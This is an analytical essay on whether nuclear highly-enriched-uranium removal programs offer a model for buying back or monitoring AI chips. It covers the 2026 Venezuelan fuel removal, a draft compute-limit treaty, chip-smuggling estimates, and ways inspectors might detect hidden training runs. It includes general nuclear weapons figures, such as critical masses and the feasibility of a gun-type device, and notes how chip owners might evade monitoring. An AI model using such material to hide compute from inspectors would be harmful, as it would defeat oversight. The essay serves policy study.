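# Where nuclear material removal fails as a model for AI accelerator buybacks

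## What did nuclear removal programs do, and what would a chip buyback do?

In nuclear removal programs, governments take weapons-usable material away from civilian sites, usually to the country that supplied it. Most of that material is highly enriched uranium, which the United States, the Soviet Union and a few other suppliers sent abroad during the Cold War as fuel for research reactors. Since the 1990s, officials have been removing it by negotiating with the institutes and governments that hold it and paying much of the cost.

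Some proposals for controlling advanced AI would treat computer chips in a similar way. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized processors. Governments could buy the ones already in private hands, or pay their owners to move them into buildings open to inspection. In both cases, a dangerous project requires a scarce physical item that civilians hold for ordinary reasons. How much a chip program could learn from the uranium programs depends on what those programs did, and they were slower and smaller than the subject might suggest.

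### Enriched uranium and how it got abroad

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Low enriched uranium (LEU) contains more uranium-235 than natural uranium but less than 20%, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20% or more. Research reactors can run on either. A bomb maker wants HEU, and needs less of it at higher enrichment.

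The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, uses a unit called the significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium (HEU), it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. Because only the uranium-235 counts, one significant quantity is about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment but 125 kg at 20%.

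The first exported reactors, which President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program began sending abroad in the 1950s, ran on low-enriched uranium (LEU). The LEU fuel of the day limited reactor power, so designers turned to highly enriched uranium (HEU), according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2017). Suppliers then exported HEU for decades. India's 1974 nuclear test, which India described as peaceful, led them to reconsider, and in 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union each started work on converting the reactors to LEU. After the attacks of September 2001, concern shifted towards terrorists stealing the fuel from a poorly guarded institute.

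Getting a working reactor off HEU takes three steps. Engineers develop a suitable LEU fuel, the operator converts the reactor to it, and then the old HEU, both fresh and spent, is removed. If the reactor has already shut down, as it had in Venezuela, only the removal is left.

### One removal: Venezuela, 2026

The RV-1 reactor stands at the Venezuelan Institute for Scientific Research, 15 km southwest of Caracas. It ran for three decades on American and British fuel and shut down in 1991. Most of the American fuel went to the United States in two shipments, 54 spent assemblies in October 1998 and two more in November 1999, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026). The British fuel stayed for another 26 years. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes the American take-back program of that period as accepting only fuel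 of US origin, which is likely why the British fuel was left behind.

*SRS Supports NNSA in Landmark Venezuelan Fuel Receipt Mission* (DOE Office of Environmental Management, 2026) lists the remaining material as 20 British assemblies, two American fuel plates and six "coupons". It contained 13.5 kg of uranium, which was enriched to just above 20% according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. That is roughly 2.7 kg of uranium-235, or about a ninth of a significant quantity.

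The removal came after the Trump administration ousted and arrested Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 (Nuclear News, *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor*, 2026). The two sides first discussed the uranium in February, when the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, visited the country. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Department of Energy that runs these removals, led the American side. Its Venezuelan partners were the science ministry and the institute, under what MercoPress (2026) calls a transitional government. British experts and the IAEA also took part.

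In March a team led by the contractor that runs the Savannah River Site, a federal nuclear complex in South Carolina, went to inspect the reactor. They needed to know what equipment was there, what they would have to bring and whether it would all fit. They also had to work out the permits and paperwork for two countries. At Savannah River, staff retrained operators and prepared the equipment for receiving the fuel.

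MercoPress dates the extraction to 18–29 April. Technicians loaded the fuel into an American spent-fuel cask, a heavily shielded container, and the IAEA kept the material under safeguards throughout, according to World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela*. A convoy then took the cask about 160 km by road to Puerto Cabello. The Washington Examiner's *US removes highly enriched uranium from Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) reports that the convoy travelled at night under Venezuelan military protection. At the port, the team loaded the cask onto a specialized ship from the British firm Nuclear Transport Solutions. The cask reached Charleston in early May and, after radiation surveys at the port, went overland to Savannah River.

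The removal was completed less than six weeks after the first site visit, according to NNSA (2026), which announced the result on 8 May. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, said the teams had "completed in months what would have normally taken years". He was praising the president, so the claim should be discounted somewhat, but it does acknowledge that such work normally takes years. The government that agreed to the removal had come to power after Washington removed its predecessor, so it was not going to negotiate for long. The case is therefore good evidence of how quickly material can be packed and shipped, but weak evidence of how long a holder usually takes to agree.

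NNSA's announcement includes no cost figure and no mention of payment to Venezuela. The institute got rid of spent fuel it had not needed since 1991. The uranium left Venezuela as HEU, and in late June it was in storage at Savannah River's L Area. The site plans to send it later to H Canyon, its chemical separations plant, which will recover the HEU and convert it to high-assay LEU, the grade just under the 20% line, for new American reactors.

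### The size of the whole effort

Both the IAEA and NNSA report totals for the worldwide effort. According to World Nuclear News, the IAEA counts 111 research reactors and medical isotope facilities converted to LEU or confirmed shut, and more than 6,930 kg of HEU returned to its country of origin or otherwise dealt with. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* credits NNSA with 111 facilities as of the end of fiscal year 2025, so the two figures are very probably the same count. NNSA's figure for material is higher, at over 7,350 kg since 1996, but it includes plutonium. Neither material total can be converted into significant quantities, because both combine uranium enriched to 20% with uranium enriched to 90%.

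Most of the material moved in small shipments. Russia began taking back Soviet-supplied HEU in 2002, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies credits that program with removing nearly 2,160 kg from 14 countries in 61 shipments, or about 35 kg per shipment. The American program for spent research fuel had by then received nearly 1,200 kg of HEU since 1996, in almost 11,600 fuel assemblies. A few removals were larger or more dramatic. In Project Sapphire, in 1994, the United States removed 581 kg of weapons-grade HEU from Kazakhstan, some of it from a metallurgy plant that had poor security and had allegedly drawn Iran's interest. Four years later, a similar operation in Georgia removed 4.3 kg.

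A related success came from changing an industrial process so that it no longer needed HEU, rather than from removing old fuel. At the turn of the century, producers of molybdenum-99, an isotope that hospitals use in millions of scans and tests a year, consumed 40 to 50 kg of HEU annually. They now use none, according to *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit.

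Sources differ on how many countries have been cleared of weapons-usable nuclear material. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies counted 29 countries plus Taiwan by the end of the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit. Its later report, *The Final Stretch* (2020), gave 33 plus Taiwan. In 2026, NTI counted 25 countries that had removed all their HEU or separated plutonium over the past two decades, and 24 that still held some. The 25 and the 33 need not conflict, since NTI's figure excludes countries that finished earlier and includes plutonium.

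Adding Venezuela does not necessarily bring the number of cleared countries to 34, because some earlier tallies may already have counted it as clear. At the 2016 summit, officials announced that Argentina's last HEU had been removed and that Latin America and the Caribbean were therefore free of the material, but the British fuel was still in Caracas. NTI describes Venezuela as a country not publicly known to possess weapons-usable material, while the Washington Examiner says the existence of the uranium had long been known. Perhaps both are right, and specialists knew about material that the public lists left out.

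Norway was supposed to be the 34th country to eliminate its HEU. It signed a memorandum with the United States in 2021 to dilute the material to LEU, as Nuclear News reported in *U.S. to help rid Norway of HEU* (2021). Five years later, the Department of Energy is still asking for money to ship the equipment there. Norway is a rich, friendly state that wants the material gone, yet the job has outlasted the US administration that signed the memorandum. According to NTI, no country had finished eliminating its HEU in the eight years before experts met in Oslo in March 2026, shortly before the Venezuelan shipment.

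Nuclear removal budgets are small by the standards of defense or computing. Congress gave NNSA's removal and elimination subprogram $37.7 million for fiscal year 2026. The request for 2027 is $68.9 million, with much of the increase for new equipment, and the target for that year is 15 kg of material. The subprogram surveys what civilian sites abroad hold and decides which stocks to pursue. It then helps the host country with permits, stabilizes and packs the material, and arranges transport. It can also offer "replacement LEU or other incentives", in the budget's words. Holders are therefore often compensated in kind, with new fuel or by having someone else take responsibility for awkward nuclear waste. With only 15 kg to collect in a year, officials can treat every holder as a separate diplomatic project.

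### Chips, and the ways a government might get at them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual unit for comparing these chips, so a chip that does twice as much work per second as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. The conversion is a little rough because chips differ in memory and in how fast they run at different numerical precisions.

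H100-equivalents measure how much computing hardware someone holds. The computation done on that hardware is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total FLOP used in it. On paper, an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at a precision common in training. If each chip achieves 40% of that in practice, 16 H100s running together would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

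In a buyback, a government pays owners to give up chips for destruction, storage or transfer to a controlled site. Monitored hosting is milder because the owner keeps title to the chips and can go on using them within the rules, but must house them in a facility open to inspection. Seizure takes chips without the owner's consent, with or without compensation. Export controls stop sellers from supplying certain buyers. They can keep a stock of chips from growing, but they do not retrieve the installed base, meaning all the AI chips already sold and still usable, whoever holds them.

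These categories overlap when a government has real power over the owner. If the owner faces confiscation for refusing to sell, a purchase is close to a compensated seizure.

That ambiguity matters for one of the more explicit proposals, a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organization. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is strict enough to have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that the paper estimates took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

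To enforce such limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Any networked cluster or other set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power would count as a "covered chip cluster". Its owner would have to declare it to the national authorities and keep it in a monitored facility. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could become such a facility if its operator can fit it with tamper-evident equipment and adequate security. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a manageable number of shared sites.

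Compensation enters as one tool among many for getting this done, beside sales records, inspections and satellite images. Under the heading "Storage and Compensation Programs", Scher and colleagues sketch a few forms it could take:

- The government buys the chips outright and places them in a monitored cluster.
- The owner keeps control of the chips but houses them in a monitored facility.
- The government adds inducements, with subsidized electricity as the example.
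- The government buys broken chips at a reduced price and certifies their destruction, so that nobody repairs them and runs them somewhere out of sight.

According to the paper, programs like these could account for a large fraction of the consolidation each country has to carry out. The outline is only a few sentences long and gives no prices or budget.

Unlike a gun amnesty that scraps the weapons it collects, this scheme keeps working chips intact. An outright purchase transfers them to a new owner and moves them to a monitored cluster, where they can continue permitted work such as running existing models. Only broken chips are certain to be shredded.

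Anyone above the 16-chip line must also declare and consolidate their chips, whether or not they like the offer, so the payment rewards prompt cooperation with something the law already requires. The draft also includes harsher measures, such as export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort it lets states seize or destroy clusters being used to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement. A voluntary buyback would be weaker and would presumably have to pay more per chip.

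Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They present it as an end point, with stages leading up to it.

### Where the nuclear comparison comes from

Writers on AI governance compared computing power to uranium before anyone drafted a compensation scheme for chips. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues devoted an appendix of their paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* to what they call the compute-uranium analogy. They describe each as a physical input to a technology with both civilian and dangerous uses. Both are hard to produce, and an outsider can in principle measure how much of either somebody has. They conclude that a government that can monitor the supply of such an input and direct who gets it has some control over the technology.

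A year earlier, Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* examined how states checked one another's compliance with several kinds of nuclear agreement, and whether they could do the same for rules on AI chips. Baker concludes that if governments prepare well enough, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors and negotiators have already coped with. That preparation includes developing ways to inspect hardware without exposing its owner's secrets, and setting up a partial monitoring system before there is a treaty.

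Sastry and colleagues discuss how to monitor and direct the supply of computing power, and Baker discusses how to check that parties keep a promise. Neither work makes an argument about removal. Everything they say about uranium could be true without showing whether a government could buy back a hundred thousand chips, from whom, or at what price.

The MIRI draft also uses nuclear history mostly as a model for monitoring and inspection. Its remote monitoring provisions borrow wording from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and its inspectors could draw on IAEA practice for interviewing people at a site. Its closest example of paying for nuclear restraint is the International Science and Technology Center, which it cites as a precedent for its research controls. The center, founded in 1994, paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere,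 but it did not remove uranium. The draft's passage on compensating chip owners cites no precedent.

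## Can the stock and its holders be found?

A government cannot make a buyback offer until it knows who holds the goods. Finding the holders of research-reactor uranium was manageable. The few states that had exported it had records of the shipments. The fuel was of little use outside a reactor, which stays in one place and needs an operator and, normally, a license. Most countries also have safeguards agreements, under which they declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and inspectors compare the declarations with what is on site. Anyone listing sites to visit could check these records against one another.

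AI chips also leave records, mostly commercial ones. An analyst can use these records to estimate how much computing power the world has and which companies bought most of it. Locating a particular chip is much harder.

### The list of reactors

Congress asked the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review the effort to convert civilian research reactors from HEU to other fuel. In 2015 the committee preparing the resulting report, *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), had to list the reactors still running on HEU.

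In 2005, American budget documents gave a target of 105 reactors to convert or shut down by 2014. By 2014 the target was 200 reactors and the deadline was 2035. Most of the growth probably came from wider eligibility rules rather than from finding more reactors. At first the program covered only reactors that the United States had supplied abroad. By the mid-1980s it also covered American reactors. From 2004 it added reactors of neither American nor Russian design, and more of the critical assemblies, which are very low-power reactors that physicists use to test core designs. The budget documents already put the number of reactors fueled with highly enriched uranium worldwide at 207 in 2007, some of them military, when only 129 were in the program.

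The committee started from existing lists, including those of the conversion program, the International Panel on Fissile Materials, NTI and the IAEA's reactor database. The IAEA was working on a similar list, so the two held a joint three-day meeting in Vienna in July 2015. Specialists from France, Russia and the United States, the countries with the most such reactors, reviewed their own countries' entries, and an invited expert covered most of the others. They agreed on 72 reactors. The committee then added a French reactor still under construction and a Belarusian critical assembly called Crystal, for a total of 74 reactors in 18 countries, 32 of them in Russia.

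Several questions kept coming back during the three days, as the National Academies record in their summary of the meeting:

- Kyoto University had three reactors but only enough fuel for two. The meeting listed two, while Japan and the IAEA count the whole place as one facility.
- French experts wanted their Eole critical assembly taken off because it ran on LEU. It was unclear whether a licensed HEU core was still on site.
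- Some reactors did both civilian and military work. Participants counted these as civilian and dropped the label "dual-use", so that the list would not give away anything about the military side.
- Nobody could say whether a North Korean critical assembly used HEU or LEU, or even whether it still existed. It stayed on the list.

In Vienna, the experts discussed Crystal as a reactor that had shut down with its fuel still in Belarus, but the committee, citing a 2013 paper, added it as an operating reactor. The IAEA's database could not resolve such discrepancies. Some of its more than 770 entries were out of date, and the staff could change them only on information from operators or official sources.

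The disputed cases involve named facilities at known addresses, including the doubtful North Korean assembly, which was at the Yongbyon nuclear center. If every disputed case had been decided differently, the total would have changed by a handful.

The list had a more serious gap, because it covered reactors rather than uranium. Participants had agreed not to discuss how much HEU each site held or how enriched it was. Their rules also excluded idle facilities whose fuel was no longer licensed, such as Chaika and Filin in Belarus, which still stored HEU. Venezuela's RV-1 and its leftover British fuel do not appear either, probably because the reactor had long been shut. A removal team working only from the 74 entries would have missed all three. Still, specialists knew about the fuel in each case, and the IAEA keeps fuel details in a restricted part of its database that each country fills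 in for itself.

### How many chips there are, and who owns them

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these may have been running by then, if chips take three months to go into operation after sale. The stock has grown a good deal since. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the supplier Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

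Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the 20 million from company revenue, prices, media reports and chip designers' disclosures, rather than from a count. It covers the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and converts each chip to H100 equivalents by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. For most individual chips and quarters, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom. The estimates don't subtract chips that have broken or been retired, but old chips are a small part of the total because sales are growing so fast.

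Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google has the most. The US government could therefore reach most of the stock by contacting these five companies, which is fewer holders than the nuclear programs ever had to contact.

The other 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, is harder to trace. Epoch AI says it has no definitive breakdown of owners, and it puts a significant minority of the total under "Other", meaning customers that aren't big cloud companies, leading AI developers or Chinese. Even for the named companies, it infers much of the split from Nvidia's earnings commentary and the buyers' capital spending. These are reasonable ways to estimate market share, but an inspector could not use them to locate the chips.

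Estimates by country are rougher still. Epoch AI's smuggling research implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or a tenth of the world total. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, a small data project, gets a similar share from a different Epoch AI dataset. It covers 482 computing clusters with a known location and speed, and places 77.6% of their capacity in the United States and 10.8% in China. The agreement lends the estimate some support, but both calculations rely on Epoch AI, and public sources on China are thin. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that another Epoch AI dataset includes only three Chinese data centers out of 86, because so few in China can be verified from open sources.

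### Where the trail breaks

A chip maker can identify the units it has made and the customers it shipped them to, but often the customer is a server manufacturer such as Supermicro or Dell, which installs the chips in its own machines and sells them to a cloud company, a university or a dealer. An inspector who has reached a machine can use serial numbers to check it against the sales record, but they don't help much in deciding which building to visit.

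When AI chips are leased, the owner and the user are different companies. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but the two companies own very little of that hardware and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, a data center in Tennessee, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. A buyback offer goes to the owner, so leasing is a fairly minor obstacle to making one. It matters more for monitoring, since only the owner's customer records would show who was training what. Outsiders have trouble working out even how much each developer uses. OpenAI has published more about its capacity than any other leading developer, yet Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's use is still more than 900,000 H100-equivalents wide.

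Resale and smuggling damage the records more. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. A trade in banned chips followed. In the largest criminal case so far, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half the total did.

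Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is a more useful case for anyone planning a search, because Nvidia did try to count its chips. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 of them by late 2025, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. No court has established what happened to the other 50,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) allows that none of them may have gone to China, while C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, says the company's network of owners may have ties to China. Nvidia had the sales records and access to the buildings, and more than a third of the chips were still missing from its count.

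Other cases are small. One involved a college student with six chips, and another involved a merchant in Shenzhen with 60. In 2024, reporters found 70 to 100 sellers in China, many of whom offered dozens of chips.

Researchers have made three main attempts to add all this up. The first was a 2025 study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They multiplied the likely number of Chinese vendors by the likely sales of each and got 140,000 chips for 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used their figure to project sales for 2025.

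Epoch AI's estimate is the newest and most elaborate, and it blends the results of two methods. The first started with allegations of diverted or missing chips, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total to account for claims that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling. This gave about 530,000. The second method updated the one CNAS used, allowing for 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and for chips that buyers bring in without a vendor, and gave about 700,000.

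| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled to China | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three results are not fully independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and half of Epoch AI's method also comes from CNAS, so an error in the original guess about vendors would affect all three. Customs data offer a separate check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This covers only one route, and some of it may overlap with the known cases, but it makes the bottom of Epoch AI's range look better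 supported than the top.

The central estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock and about a third of China's. These chips have dropped out of American records, but they are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese authorities, because selling them is legal inside China and the sellers advertise. Chinese police could probably find many of them if Beijing joined an agreement of the kind Scher and colleagues propose, but the United States could not expect that help if it ran a buyback alone.

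A chip program may also face more concealment than these figures suggest. The smuggling arose from a ban on supplying one country, while a rule that made owners everywhere declare and move their chips would give many more people a motive to hide their ownership records.

### Looking for sites instead of chips

Defenders of the nuclear comparison have a good answer to these objections. Removal teams looked for reactors rather than for each kilogram of uranium. By the same logic, a chip program should look for data centers, and it could accept some missing chips as long as it found every site that could host a large training run.

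The big sites are easy to find. According to *AI data centers*, a database that the private research group Epoch AI built from public information, 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. Epoch AI gets its first leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and older databases, then estimates each site's capacity from satellite images and permits. The chillers on a large data center are too big to hide. The method can also work in China, where Epoch AI put the capacity of a Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world.

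Leading developers also have reasons to keep building on this scale. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* notes that AI progress has depended on exponentially larger machines, and that the computation used for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. In August 2024 the largest known site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. By June 2025 the largest had 300,000, or 1.5% of all the chips sold by the end of that year.

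HEU consumption was similarly concentrated. The National Academies found that seven reactors used 80% of the HEU that civilian research reactors consumed each year. Officials still couldn't ignore the other sites, because some critical assemblies that consume none hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms of lightly irradiated HEU. The smaller sites were manageable because there was already a record of them.

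For chips, written records are less complete for smaller clusters. The 86 sites leave out 56% of computing power, though a government could find much of the remainder by asking the five big owners. Public datasets track large facilities, so they contain little information about how many smaller clusters there are of each size. It is still possible to work out what a cluster of a given size would need and what it could do.

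The table below doubles the H100's rated power of 700 watts, since Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. It also assumes, as Scher and colleagues do in their cost estimates, that chips achieve half of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so each H100-equivalent performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The target is 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in their draft treaty.

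| H100-equivalents in one cluster | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 280 MW | 83 minutes |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days |
| 100 | 140 kW | 4 months |
| 16 | 22 kW | 2 years |

These times are somewhat optimistic. Slower 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak would make them all two and a half times longer, and 200,000 chips would waste much of their capacity on such a short run. The power figures are pessimistic, because newer chips do more work per watt than an H100.

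A 100,000-chip cluster uses as much electricity as about 110,000 American homes and needs a grid connection and cooling to match, so analysts can find it in satellite images. At 10,000 chips, the load is ordinary for a commercial data center, and an image of the roof may not distinguish AI chips from other servers. A thousand chips could sit in a rented part of a building, and sixteen H100s fit in two servers.

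Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and police to find what the satellites miss by combining supply-chain records and mandatory reporting with electricity monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Electricity monitoring might still detect a thousand chips if inspectors already suspected the building. To find a hundred chips, inspectors would depend mainly on sales records and people willing to talk, and the Megaspeed count suggests that sales records may be unreliable.

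### Missing one percent

Suppose a nuclear removal program and an accelerator buyback each missed 1% of their targets. For the 6,930 kg of HEU in the IAEA's tally, that would be 69 kg, which is 2.8 significant quantities if it is nearly pure uranium-235 and a little over half of one at 20% enrichment. The National Academies put the world's civilian HEU stock at slightly more than 60 tons in 2016, and 1% of that could be as much as 24 significant quantities. So a 1% miss is a serious failure for uranium too. The committee wrote that the true measure of success was the vulnerability of a single bomb's worth, wherever it was.

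If one percent of 20 million H100-equivalents were missing, that would be 200,000. How much this matters depends on how the missing chips are arranged. On one network, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP every 83 minutes, but a site of that size would be hard to overlook. Colossus 1, which had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, was one of the best-known buildings in the industry.

At the other extreme, the same chips could be split into 12,500 clusters of 16. Each cluster would need about two years to reach the limit. The draft treaty also would not require clusters of exactly 16 to be declared.

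In the intermediate case, the 200,000 missed chips are divided into 200 clusters of 1,000, any one of which could exceed the training limit in 12 days while drawing 1.4 MW. Inspectors who found 199 clusters would still have missed one that could do a forbidden training run, and they would have no good way of knowing it was there. The total stock of 20 million is an estimate, so a program that had collected 19.8 million H100-equivalents might have 99% of the stock, or 90% if the true figure were 22 million. Perhaps 4 million chips were in transit or awaiting installation at the end of 2025, twenty times the number the program is assumed to have missed.

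Whether searching by site is good enough depends on how much computation is dangerous. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand chips would need more than three years to reach it and 100,000 chips would need 12 days. Inspectors could then concentrate on large data centers, and a list of a few hundred entries might cover nearly everything that mattered. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to find clusters a hundred times smaller, and nobody has listed those. Scher and colleagues chose the lower figure because nobody knows where the danger starts, and they expect that better algorithms will let developers do more with the same amount of computation. If they are right, inspectors will have to find smaller and smaller clusters over time.

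## What makes the stock dangerous, and what do its owners lose without it?

HEU is dangerous wherever it ends up, because it can become part of a bomb. An AI chip adds to a dangerous project only while someone runs it with many others on a particular kind of task. A government may therefore be able to leave chips with their owners and monitor their use, which would be a poor way to deal with loose HEU. Chips also have far more uses than reactor fuel, so their owners may lose more from a removal.

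### Danger in the material and danger in its use

The simplest nuclear weapon is a gun-type device, which fires together two pieces of HEU that are each too small to explode alone. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reports a consensus among experts that a well-funded, well-organized terrorist group could build one. A bare sphere of 90% enriched uranium becomes critical, meaning it can just sustain a chain reaction, at about 56 kg. With a four-inch jacket of natural uranium that reflects escaping neutrons back, roughly 20 kg of slightly purer metal is enough. States that know how to compress the metal need less.

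HEU is only weakly radioactive, so thieves can handle it fairly safely and border guards have trouble detecting it. Spent fuel is harder to steal at first, but within months it no longer gives off enough radiation to incapacitate a thief.

Getting the material is one of the biggest obstacles to making a bomb, according to the National Academies, and anyone holding enough HEU has already overcome it. They would still need a design and people who can work the metal. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the HEU will outlast any guard force. The National Academies committee calls protection by guards, locks and record-keeping "by definition impermanent" and prefers elimination.

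Even uranium's danger depends partly on what else its holder has. Nothing changes abruptly at 20% enrichment, and the owner of an enrichment plant can turn LEU into weapons-grade material. The 20% line is a compromise between two routes to a bomb, plutonium and HEU. A 40-megawatt reactor running on natural uranium makes about 8 kg of plutonium a year, enough for at least one weapon. A similar reactor running on weapons-grade HEU makes less than 100 g, but it needs about 30 kg of fresh HEU a year. Fuel at about 20% gives a bomb maker the least usable material overall. Swapping HEU for LEU leaves some risk, but it may prevent anyone but a state from making a bomb.

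A single AI chip is much further from being a weapon. Besides chips, Sastry and colleagues list data, algorithms and skilled people as inputs to AI development, and a large training run also needs fast network links and a lot of power. Comparing chips with uranium, they concede that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like the material inside it. On that reading, the data center corresponds to the enrichment plant and the trained model to HEU.

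A chip buyback could come too late in a way that a uranium removal could not. If a government buys the chips after a dangerous model has finished training, the model's weights still exist. The weights are a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy, whereas nobody can copy HEU after it has left for Savannah River. Running the model also takes much less computing power than training it did. Sastry and colleagues warn that if a developer released the weights, a person with moderate expertise could skip the expensive training, and they see no obvious nuclear parallel.

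Before such a model exists, the dependence on use works in the government's favor, because inspectors can check the use and leave the chip where it is. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power draw
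- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Inspectors would have to check that the declared jobs were what the owner claimed, and that no large job went undeclared. If a data center reported that it spent March running a chatbot, inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work on machines they trust, then compare the total declared work with the power readings. A hidden training run should appear as electricity or network traffic that the declared work doesn't account for.

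Much of this technology does not exist yet, or nobody has tested it against a determined cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that owners will be able to get around the chip features and monitoring devices until research advances substantially. Interviews and whistleblower programs need less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

Inspecting chips, like guarding HEU, works only as long as it continues, but a single failure does less harm. Someone who steals 25 kg of uranium-235 in one night has it for good, while someone who evades chip inspectors has to keep evading them until the run is finished. Baker and colleagues have in mind runs that use thousands of chips for multiple months, which gives inspectors many chances to catch them.

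Baker and colleagues' approach doesn't fit the strictest proposals, though. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, 2,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in two months, ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Much smaller runs would also break that limit, and Baker and colleagues deliberately don't cover them.

### How operators gave up HEU and kept their reactors

Research reactors exist to produce neutrons. Scientists aim neutron beams at materials to study their structure. Companies use the neutrons to dope silicon for semiconductors, turning a few silicon atoms into phosphorus to change how the crystal conducts electricity. Medical isotope producers put small uranium targets in a reactor and extract molybdenum-99 from the fission products.

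HEU lets a designer fit a lot of uranium-235 into a small core and get a more intense supply of neutrons, which is why some foreign reactors switched from LEU to HEU after 1958.

Conversion back to LEU is possible because a reactor needs a certain amount of uranium-235 in its core, but that uranium-235 can be too diluted for a bomb. A fuel maker can therefore keep the uranium-235 and add uranium-238, provided there is room for it.

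Going from 90% to 20% enrichment takes 4.5 times as much uranium to keep the amount of uranium-235 the same. The extra uranium-238 also absorbs neutrons, so the fuel needs still more uranium to compensate. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies puts the total at 6.5 times for the high-performance reactors. Many lower-powered reactors can run on existing fuels, particularly since denser silicide fuels arrived in the late 1980s.

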